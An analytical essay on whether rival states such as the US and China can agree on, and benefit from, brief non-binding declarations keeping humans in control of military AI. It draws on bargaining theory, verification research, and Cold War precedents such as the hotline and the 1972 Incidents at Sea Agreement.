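# Small Declarations on Human Control of Military AI Between Adversaries: Can They Be Agreed, and Do They Matter?

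## What a small declaration on human control is

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after their talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

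The United States and China, two nuclear-armed rivals, have apparently agreed on the principle that humans should stay in charge of military AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, or defined a "major" military action. This raises the questions of whether adversaries can make such promises and whether the promises do any good.

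A declaration is a public statement of intent by states that is politically but not legally binding. A state that breaks one loses some credibility but cannot be taken to court for it. A small declaration covers one narrow point, requires few concessions, and does not limit weapons numbers or research. In November 2024, for example, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control means that a person with enough time, information and authority makes a given military decision or can stop it, though states disagree on how much this requires.

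### Where AI meets military decisions

Military writers often classify human control by the person's role in relation to the machine. With a human *in the loop*, the machine proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A more demanding standard also covers the quality of the person's judgement, which neither phrase addresses. It requires the person to understand what the system proposes, have some basis for trusting or doubting it, and have the time and authority to refuse. AI enters military decisions at three main points, and which standard matters depends on the point.

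One example is nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Even if no state lets software order a launch, software can shape the steps that lead to the order. An essay in the online strategy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI used for early warning may produce skewed or invented analysis of an incoming nuclear threat. If a model classifies a satellite reading as a missile launch and a president orders retaliation, the president is formally in the loop but has exercised very little control, having had only a few minutes to decide and no independent check on the reading.

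AI could also affect a nuclear system from outside. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, experts from both countries describe an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, argues that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks. A promise about launch decisions alone would not cover the order to start such a cyberattack, which someone far below a president might give.

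A decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in the spring of 2026 over a false AI-generated intelligence report, while American forces were operating against Iran. Requiring a human in the loop adds nothing in such a case, because a decision-support system has one by definition. The officer who reads the report needs to be able to find out where it came from and safely delay acting on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. A commander who approved every recommendation without reading it would still satisfy a rule that only required a human to take part.

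An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. One example is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles an area until its sensors pick up a certain type of radar and then dives on it. The person who launches it has matched it to a general type of target. According to a description discussed in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the disarmament group Article 36, that person does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. No one is "in the loop" to approve each strike, though someone might be "on the loop", able to supervise and intervene, if the radio link holds. Otherwise, all human control comes before launch, when a commander sets the area,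 the duration and the kind of target, and accepts whatever the weapon does within those limits.

Governments disagree about whether that is enough. Their main forum is a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. The group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates then had to discuss whether a human can exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects its target. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that it reads the phrase as not requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Article 36, by contrast, wants the rules for autonomous weapons to cover systems that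 need only nominal human input after activation, so that a token button-press does not exempt a system from them.

The Trump-Xi agreement has the same gap. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), asked whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, the Chinese author of the expert proposals, wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" because without one, both could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

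### Declarations, confidence-building measures, codes and treaties

States that want to restrain each other can use several kinds of instrument, which public discussion often confuses. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that makes a state's conduct easier for rivals to interpret without limiting its forces. A politically binding code is longer than a declaration and sets out rules of conduct, often with procedures for reporting and review, but unlike a treaty it creates no legal duty. These instruments also differ in verification, which is how one state checks whether another is doing what it promised.

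| Form | Legal force | Usual scope | Cost to the state | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | None | One principle or a short list | Low; mostly reputation | Usually none |
| Confidence-building measure | Usually none | A practice, such as a hotline or a notice | Some openness and staff time | Partly built in: the notice arrives or it does not |
| Politically binding code | None | A set of rules of conduct | Some freedom of action | Reports, sometimes visits |
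| Treaty | Binding in international law | Often numbers or types of weapon | Can be high | Often data exchange and inspection, sometimes none |

Real agreements can fit more than one of these rows. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists data exchanges required by a treaty among its historical examples of confidence-building measures. The Vienna Document of 2011, under which states in and beyond Europe share information about their armed forces, is politically binding and consists of confidence-building measures. An agreement's subject also doesn't determine its legal force. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN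 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Making an agreement legally binding does less to make it last than one might expect. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information under the Vienna Document, which War on the Rocks cites as an example of how easily states can drop voluntary measures. But Japan also withdrew from the interwar naval treaties, which were legally binding.

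A small declaration on human control is at the light end of all four scales. It has no legal force. It covers a single principle, though the wording can make that principle much wider than it looks. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions" in the same sentence. The first phrase would seem to cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, and the second presumably would not. The declaration also seems to require the parties to give up little, since Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. It has no means of verification so far, and adding one will be hard, because an inspector checking whether an officer had time to think before approving a strike has much less to examine than one counting missile silos.

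Confidence-building measures have some advantages over treaties as a starting point. Shoker and colleagues point out that they can involve fewer negotiating parties, which saves time and money on bargaining, and that they attract governments unwilling to stake their full credibility on a formal text. States can easily modify or discard them as the technology changes. They can also "start small" and grow into formal rules, which workshop participants thought especially useful where trust is low. These advantages also apply to small declarations, but a bare statement of principle, unlike a hotline, gives the other side nothing to use. This is why bargaining theorists are interested in costly signals, which are acts that would burden a state intending to cheat more than a sincere one.

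### Why rivals might want one, and why they might not

The case for a small declaration starts from the risk of a war that neither side wants. Shoker and colleagues describe three ways such a war could start. In an accident, the AI system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, the system may work as designed, but leaders or operators use it inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. In unintentional conflict, a state struggles to show its rival what it means by its actions because nobody can predict how an algorithm will behave.

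Speed makes all of these worse. In a scenario from the US-Chinese expert proposals, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country reads the response as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If both sides kept a person between detection and response, someone would at least have a chance to ask what happened before responding.

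Officials on both sides have voiced this worry. In a speech covered by ChinaTechNews.com in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the wider US-Chinese dialogue on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A 2021 Chinese position paper, quoted by War on the Rocks, listed strategic miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable issue the two governments could discuss, since both want to avoid unintended escalation, but it expects no wider reconciliation from such talks. War on the Rocks adds that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can also serve as early warning.

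A declaration that both sides believe could make accidents rarer, but it could also make them harder to excuse. If a state has promised that humans authorise every major attack and one of its systems then attacks by mistake, the rival has more reason to think that somebody ordered it. This is one reason to pair the declaration with a channel for explanations. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline over which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing US-Chinese military line because Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She says a Chinese response may take days while the leadership decides.

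Military advantage weighs against all this. War on the Rocks quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan makes AI a central component. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Liao told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. A military with that aim gives up some speed by keeping a human check, even if the declaration itself is easy to sign.

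Secrecy is another obstacle. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities, and are even less likely to limit themselves without guarantees that adversaries will do the same. In a 2021 opinion they cite, France's Defence Ethics Committee advised continuing research on autonomy in weapons, partly to counter what an enemy might develop. A declaration does not itself require openness, but proving compliance might, because the evidence would lie in command procedures that states guard closely.

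Some analysts also doubt that the other side can be trusted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted before a Trump-Xi summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty capped battleship tonnage and seemed to work for about a decade. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the remaining parties found that they had planned their navies around limits their adversary no longer accepted.

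The naval example fits a small declaration poorly, because a promise about who decides leaves every ship and missile in place. It fits better if a state acts on the promise and slows its own forces to give officers time to think, while its rival only pretends to. That state has accepted something like the risk the R Street Institute describes. It could avoid the risk by signing and changing nothing, but then it is hard to see what the declaration would have achieved.

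### Four questions about feasibility

Asking whether such declarations are "feasible" lumps together several things that can come out differently, so it helps to take them apart.

1. Can adversaries agree the words? Vague wording makes this easier, which is also why a yes here settles little about the rest.
2. Can either side see whether the other complies? The answer may differ between a launch order, a targeting recommendation and a weapon already in flight.
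3. Does agreement show real consensus? The UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation of human control, but noted that the final version had lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The blog of the European Journal of International Law gave its post on the outcome, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"
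4. Does conduct or risk change? A government that never meant to automate a decision can keep its promise without doing anything differently. And where a promise does put a person back in charge, the danger falls only if that person, with the information and minutes available, decides better than the machine would have.

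## What bargaining theory says about promises between rivals

A promise changes a rival's behavior only if the rival would act differently once it believed the promise. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models of when that happens. In both, each of two governments decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to *restrain* (keep a person in some military decision) or *automate* (leave that decision to software). The numbers show how much one government values each outcome, and its rival has the same preferences.

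| Outcome for one government | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It automates, the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival automates | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, or "stag hunt", each government likes mutual restraint best (worth 4, say). Automating alone gives it an edge in speed but also a greater chance that its own software starts a war by mistake, so it values that outcome a little less (3). Mutual automation is worse (2), and the worst outcome is waiting for an officer's approval while the rival's machines are already firing (0). If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as automating only if *p* is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will automate,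 even though it would prefer that neither did.

Raising the 3 to 5 turns this into the prisoner's dilemma. Automating is now worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every value of *p*. No level of trust makes restraint the better choice, because even a government certain that its rival will hold back would do better by breaking its word.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that without effective verification, states deciding whether to comply with an AI treaty would face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game with little trust. Which one they face probably depends on the decision being automated. Drone combat under radio jamming looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since a weapon that needn't wait for human approval may beat one that must. Ordering a nuclear launch may be neither, because a government might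 prefer to keep a human in charge whether or not its rival does, in which case it would not need a promise from the rival.

How much a state loses if its rival cheats matters as much as how far it trusts the rival. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the assurance game, the required probability that the rival will also restrain itself would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. This is an argument for small declarations, since a state risks less harm from cheating when its promise covers few decisions or can be suspended quickly.

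### How far a signature should move belief

Suppose that sincere states restrain themselves and insincere ones don't, and that a government initially thinks there is a 50% chance its rival is sincere. The rival then signs a declaration. How much the signature should change the government's estimate depends on how many insincere states would also have signed.

Suppose there are 100 sincere states and 100 insincere ones. If signing carries almost no burden, perhaps 95 of the sincere states and 80 of the insincere ones sign. The probability that a signer is sincere is then 95/175, or 0.54, barely above the initial 0.50 and well short of the 2/3 needed for restraint, so the government still automates. If the declaration imposed a burden that only 30 of the insincere states would accept, the probability would be 95/125, or 0.76, and restraint would be the better choice.

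With these starting beliefs, a signature changes the decision only if fewer than about 48% of insincere states would sign. The easy signature could still change the decision of a government that was already nearly persuaded, with a starting belief between about 0.63 and 0.67.

Refusing to sign is more informative than signing. In the easy case, 5 sincere states and 20 insincere ones refuse, so the probability that a refuser is sincere drops from 0.50 to 0.20. This gives insincere governments a good reason to sign, which is part of why a signature is such weak evidence of sincerity.

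### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats each government as a single decision-maker that chooses once and whose choice is carried out. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) draws on arms races that did not end in war to examine what happens when states misrepresent themselves, have poor intelligence, misinterpret each other or cannot control their own side. The last of these problems is especially awkward for military AI. A president may make a promise sincerely while an understaffed regional command lets its targeting software run without review, and a rival that noticed would probably infer bad faith.

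Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, value each year at 90% of the one before, and abandon restraint for good once either catches the other cheating. A year of secret automation gains the cheat 1 point (5 instead of 4). Getting caught loses it 2 points (2 instead of 4) in every later year, which is worth 18 points today. A state that cheats therefore loses on average if the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. For a government that values each year at only half the one before, the chance would have to be above 50%. So repetition can sustain a promise between states that don't trust each other, provided that someone can detect cheating and that one year of it isn't enough to win a war.

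The example also leaves out fear. It assumes that sincere states show restraint, but in the assurance game a sincere state does so only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The rival is making the same calculation, and each knows that the other is.

### When cheap talk still coordinates

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this mutual fear. States choose whether to acquire weapons, and a small share will arm whatever the other side does. To adapt the model to automation with invented figures, suppose that 5% of governments would automate regardless. Another 10% are nervous enough to automate if they see a 5% chance that the rival will. Everyone can work this out, so the chance is now 15%, which is enough to make the next most nervous group automate too, and so on. The paper shows that if nervousness is spread across states in a particular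 way, an arms race is certain, even though each side thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is truly aggressive.

They then let the two sides talk before choosing. The talk is "cheap", meaning that messages are free to send and bind nobody, and they count treaties without an enforcing authority as cheap talk too. If truly aggressive states are rare enough, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the probability of an arms race falls from one without talk to almost zero with it.

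A simplified version has three types of state. A "very tough" state always arms. A "normal" state arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will. A "fairly tough" state wants to match the other side, so it cares most about knowing what the other side will do. The very tough and normal states both send a friendly message, because that makes the other side most likely to stay unarmed. The fairly tough state sends a hostile message, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty.

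In this model, the most peaceful and the most aggressive states both send the friendliest message, so signing a declaration does not expose a determined cheat. Talk still helps because such cheats are rare and the states in between reveal themselves. Baliga and Sjöström add that their result does not apply to decisions about starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. Cheap talk also cannot solve the problem if the danger comes from an imperfect warning system. A person who checks a false alarm might prevent a war, but that benefit comes from doing the check, which a state could require without exchanging promises with a rival.

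Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain more generally when a listener can learn from a claim that the speaker could make falsely without penalty. The speaker must want the listener to believe the claim only when it is true. In their example, a job applicant knows her own ability but the employer doesn't. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people find it stressful, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

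A promise of restraint fails that test in the assurance game. A government planning to automate still gains if its rival restrains (3 instead of 2), so it would make the same promise as a government that planned to keep it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) compares this with Farrell's view that a promise need only be self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to keep it if the listener believed it. A promise of restraint passes this weaker test in the assurance game, because keeping a promise the rival believes yields 4 and breaking it yields 3. It fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma.

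Theory alone doesn't settle whether anyone will listen. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring cheap talk completely can always be rational, though people who share a language rarely do. They also cite experiments on a related game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Talking helped the players coordinate, and several rounds seemed to work better than one. This modestly supports holding regular talks instead of issuing a single statement.

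Farrell and Rabin explain that when a speaker has a limited incentive to exaggerate, a rough claim can be believable where a precise one is not. A government might credibly say that people review its major strikes, but not how many minutes they spend doing so. This works only if both sides know what the rough claim covers. The phrase "major military actions" doesn't meet that condition as long as each government can decide for itself which actions are major.

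### Tying hands, sinking costs and reassurance

A declaration has to deter more of the insincere states to raise the 0.54 in the worked example to 0.76. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways that leaders can make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

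A public declaration on human control ties a leader's hands to some extent, but the Trump-Xi agreement does so only loosely. No text has been published, so voters or legislators cannot easily accuse a leader of breaking it. A written text naming the decisions that need a human would make this easier, as would a domestic law or military order. To sink costs, a state could train and pay the extra officers needed to review machine recommendations around the clock.

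The expense must be a greater burden for a state that plans to cheat than for an honest one. If both would gladly pay for the officers, hiring them proves nothing about intentions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, describes the condition in terms of risk: trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A state might, for example, slow down one of its own systems before its rival does. A state that values mutual restraint highly might accept that risk, while one that only wants its rival to slow down has less reason to. Kydd uses this idea to discuss the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance strategies at the end of the Cold War.

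Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. They also explain that choosing a signal is difficult because it must be costly enough to be credible, but not so costly that a sincere state is afraid to send it. A sincere state can easily make a small declaration, but the declaration is usually not costly enough to be credible.

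Other work on costly signals suggests that higher costs can make a signal more credible but don't guarantee that it is honest. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found in experiments that all four mechanisms could improve credibility when costs were high, but only one did when costs were low. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, since the state has paid for the troops and is also more likely to win a war. In his model, states sometimes bluff even with this expensive signal.

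### Why states keep promises that ask little

If the United States and China signed a declaration and neither broke it for ten years, it might still not be a success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a response to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with international agreements, even with little enforcement. Those scholars blamed most lapses on ambiguous texts, limited capacity or social and economic change.

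Downs and colleagues compare these scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends concerts, counts the mistakes and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to be broken.

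An agreement's *depth* is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II nuclear treaty, for example, was shallow because it left room for total weapons to grow by 50–70%. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat and therefore need stronger punishments. In one numerical example, two countries have tariffs of 100%. A treaty cutting them by 5% survives if each side can threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to suspend cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

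The depth of a declaration on human control, meaning how much it requires a state to change its plans, depends on the decision it covers. For nuclear launch, depth may be close to zero, if neither government planned to let software give the order. It is greater for software that recommends targets, if the state has to hire more reviewers and accept slower strikes. It would be greatest for autonomous weapons in fast combat, where waiting for a human check could lose battles. One sentence about "military decisions" can cover all of these, but perfect compliance on launch orders would be almost no evidence about the others.

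Downs and colleagues accept that even the modest regulation in shallow agreements might bring large benefits, but they warn against assuming that more demanding agreements would survive with as little enforcement.

### Checking a promise without giving too much away

Repetition can sustain a promise only if cheating has a reasonable chance of being detected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection, which could expose cheating, is itself the main obstacle to arms control. A deal must be transparent enough that a state which secretly arms is likely to get caught, but the information it reveals must not give the other side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

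In Coe and Vaynman's model, the first requirement depends on how an arming state weighs what it could gain by cheating against what it would lose if the deal collapsed, given the chance of that happening. The more valuable the deal, the less detection it needs. Spies, intercepted communications and satellite images may be enough. If they aren't, the state has to admit inspectors, and the second requirement applies, because an inspector looking for banned weapons at a base also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

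This problem seems severe for human control. A satellite cannot show whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it. Someone inside the command post might find out, but would also learn how long the review takes, and therefore how fast an attack must be to succeed before anyone responds.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell the two apart and in how widely they are integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because an inspector examining something used everywhere will see many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on both counts and looked at what agreements states had reached.

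| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range ballistic missiles) | Inspection reveals too much, but states can often rely on their own intelligence (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can often accept intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail (drones, cyber weapons, space systems) |

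Military AI appears to belong in the dead zone. War on the Rocks similarly notes that such a general-purpose technology makes it hard to detect cheating and to persuade states to disclose their capabilities. A declaration on human control avoids part of the difficulty, because states can keep the technology and nobody has to separate civilian from military software. But observers would need to tell whether a weapon waits for a person's approval before it attacks, which may be even harder. The same drone running the same program may wait for approval or complete the attack by itself, and the difference could be a setting that an operator changes in seconds.

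### The objection that small declarations are worthless

Much of this theory seems to support a simple objection. When a declaration is easy to sign, insincere states sign it as readily as sincere ones, so the signatures don't help rivals tell them apart. The declaration doesn't change what sincere states do either, because they would have shown restraint anyway.

The objection holds in a one-off prisoner's dilemma but goes too far in an assurance game, where sincere states may still automate out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström's result shows that cheap talk can sometimes stop that fear from spreading. Whether it does so between Washington and Beijing depends on how likely each thinks the other is to automate regardless, and that can't be determined from either side's public statements.

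Defenders also say that small agreements can grow. Baker found that all the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had weaker predecessors. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it starts from the systems that became strong and leaves out weak ones that stayed weak. Those predecessors also already had some means of checking compliance, which a bare declaration lacks.

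Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that rivals sometimes make lightly monitored agreements as a hedge. When a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain, states that had relied on an informal understanding may want a firmer one. On this account, a declaration that asks for nothing new could still be useful, because it gives the next government an explicit commitment to uphold or reject. A published text does this better than a minister's answer to an interviewer.

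### The objection that they create false confidence

The opposite worry is that a government will believe a declaration too readily. In the worked example, an easy signature justifies a belief of 0.54. Suppose a government treats it as a harder signature, holds a belief of 0.76 and restrains itself. Its average payoff is 2.17, whereas automating would have given it 2.54. Without the declaration, it would have automated and avoided this loss. Baliga and Sjöström give the historical example of Britain's 1935 naval accord with Germany, which Hitler signed as part of a strategy of making agreements he did not intend to respect.

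NIPP (2026), a US national-security think tank, describes how such a mistake can persist. It argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A related concern, raised in War on the Rocks, is that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. An unverifiable declaration could make this worse, since officials who would rather not find a violation may never face clear evidence of one.

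Governments may trust a declaration too much, even though a sensible government would discount a signature that requires no sacrifice. Farrell and Rabin observe that people question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should, and political leaders who have just announced an agreement have an added reason to think well of it.

A better reply is that a disappointed government may not lose much. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the government that overrated the easy signature gets 2.63 on average, slightly more than the 2.54 from automating, so its error does no harm on average. Small declarations may often have this smaller downside, because a state can restore an automatic mode much faster than it can rebuild a fleet. The reply is weakest for defences against a sudden attack, where a state might discover too late to switch back that its rival had cheated.

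## Past agreements that each side could check

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made several narrow agreements under which each side could detect violations without inspectors, because it could see the conduct they covered. For example, a ship's crew could see whether the other side's warship kept its distance. These agreements are probably the best precedents for small declarations between adversaries, though they mostly concern things that are much easier to see than an officer's judgement.

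### The hotline

American and Soviet officials had discussed a direct link between their leaders before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but did not agree to set one up until June 1963. President Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that the two governments preferred typed messages because a telephone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. Each government promised to keep its end of a teletype line working, and the other would notice a breach if its messages went unanswered. The agreement didn't cover what the leaders said, so lying over the hotline would not have broken it.

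The first substantive message came almost four years later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In it, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, agreed that the fighting should stop immediately and urged President Lyndon Johnson to put pressure on Israel. The two governments had exchanged 20 messages by the time the war ended on 10 June.

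The Soviet side started every exchange but one. The exception came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson wrote to Kosygin about it. American carrier aircraft were heading towards a war zone where the Soviet Union had ships and allies, so Moscow could have misread their movement. But US documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that officials also telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to reassure him about the aircraft. Moscow would therefore have received the explanation without the hotline, though perhaps more slowly.

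Johnson told Kosygin two weeks after the war that their messages had helped to ease the situation. Simon and Simon are more sceptical. Neither side used the hotline from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis was building and a message might have helped prevent the war. They conclude that Soviet leaders treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. They also consider it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because leaders can exchange messages faster than their diplomats can gather the information needed to answer them.

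President Richard Nixon used the hotline during the Indo-Pakistani War of 1971 and again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, according to VOA. Its effect in those cases is harder to judge. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of Cold War use, but scholars have ready access only to the 1967 correspondence. Neither superpower wanted to fight the other over the Middle East, which may explain the outcome in the 1967 and 1973 wars better than the hotline does.

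### Rules for ships and aircraft

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is stronger evidence because it required both sides to change their behavior. In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces bumped each other's ships, flew aircraft low over each other's decks and aimed weapons in mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes of the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

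Four years later, the two governments adopted rules that Pedrozo (2012) sets out in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships had to stay clear of the other side's formations and of vessels launching aircraft. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at a ship's bridge. Aircraft could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities on the high seas three to five days in advance. Crews could use signals to explain what they were doing. In the code reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009), "UY2" means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises".

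In almost every breach, the crew on the receiving end saw what happened. A crew dazzled by a searchlight could record the time and place, and its navy could complain through the other side's naval attaché. The two navies also met every year to review the incidents.

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the IncSea review worked in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. While the USS Harlan County was watching a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea, the United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans attended but declined the more extravagant social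 events, and their Soviet counterparts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement taking effect. He takes these figures from a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon, and they presumably depend on what each navy chose to record. Winkler also found a dramatic decline in the number and severity of incidents, according to an Air University review of his book on the subject.

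Some of that decline might have happened anyway. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler traced the earlier incidents partly to the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, just as the new rules were taking hold, and relations between the superpowers were improving. A harder test came later that year, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides in the war in the Middle East. Pedrozo says no serious incidents occurred between them.

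The most persuasive evidence is of particular practices that changed after a complaint. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had some reason to praise an agreement his own service ran, but he belonged to an administration that was generally very critical of Soviet conduct. The end of a distant war is also a less likely explanation for a change that follows a specific complaint than for a fall in the annual total.

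The agreement did not stop dangerous behaviour when either government had a strong reason for it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet Navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In February 1988, Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were there to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through Soviet territorial sea. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas. The two governments settled the dispute 19 months later, when Moscow accepted that warships could pass without permission.

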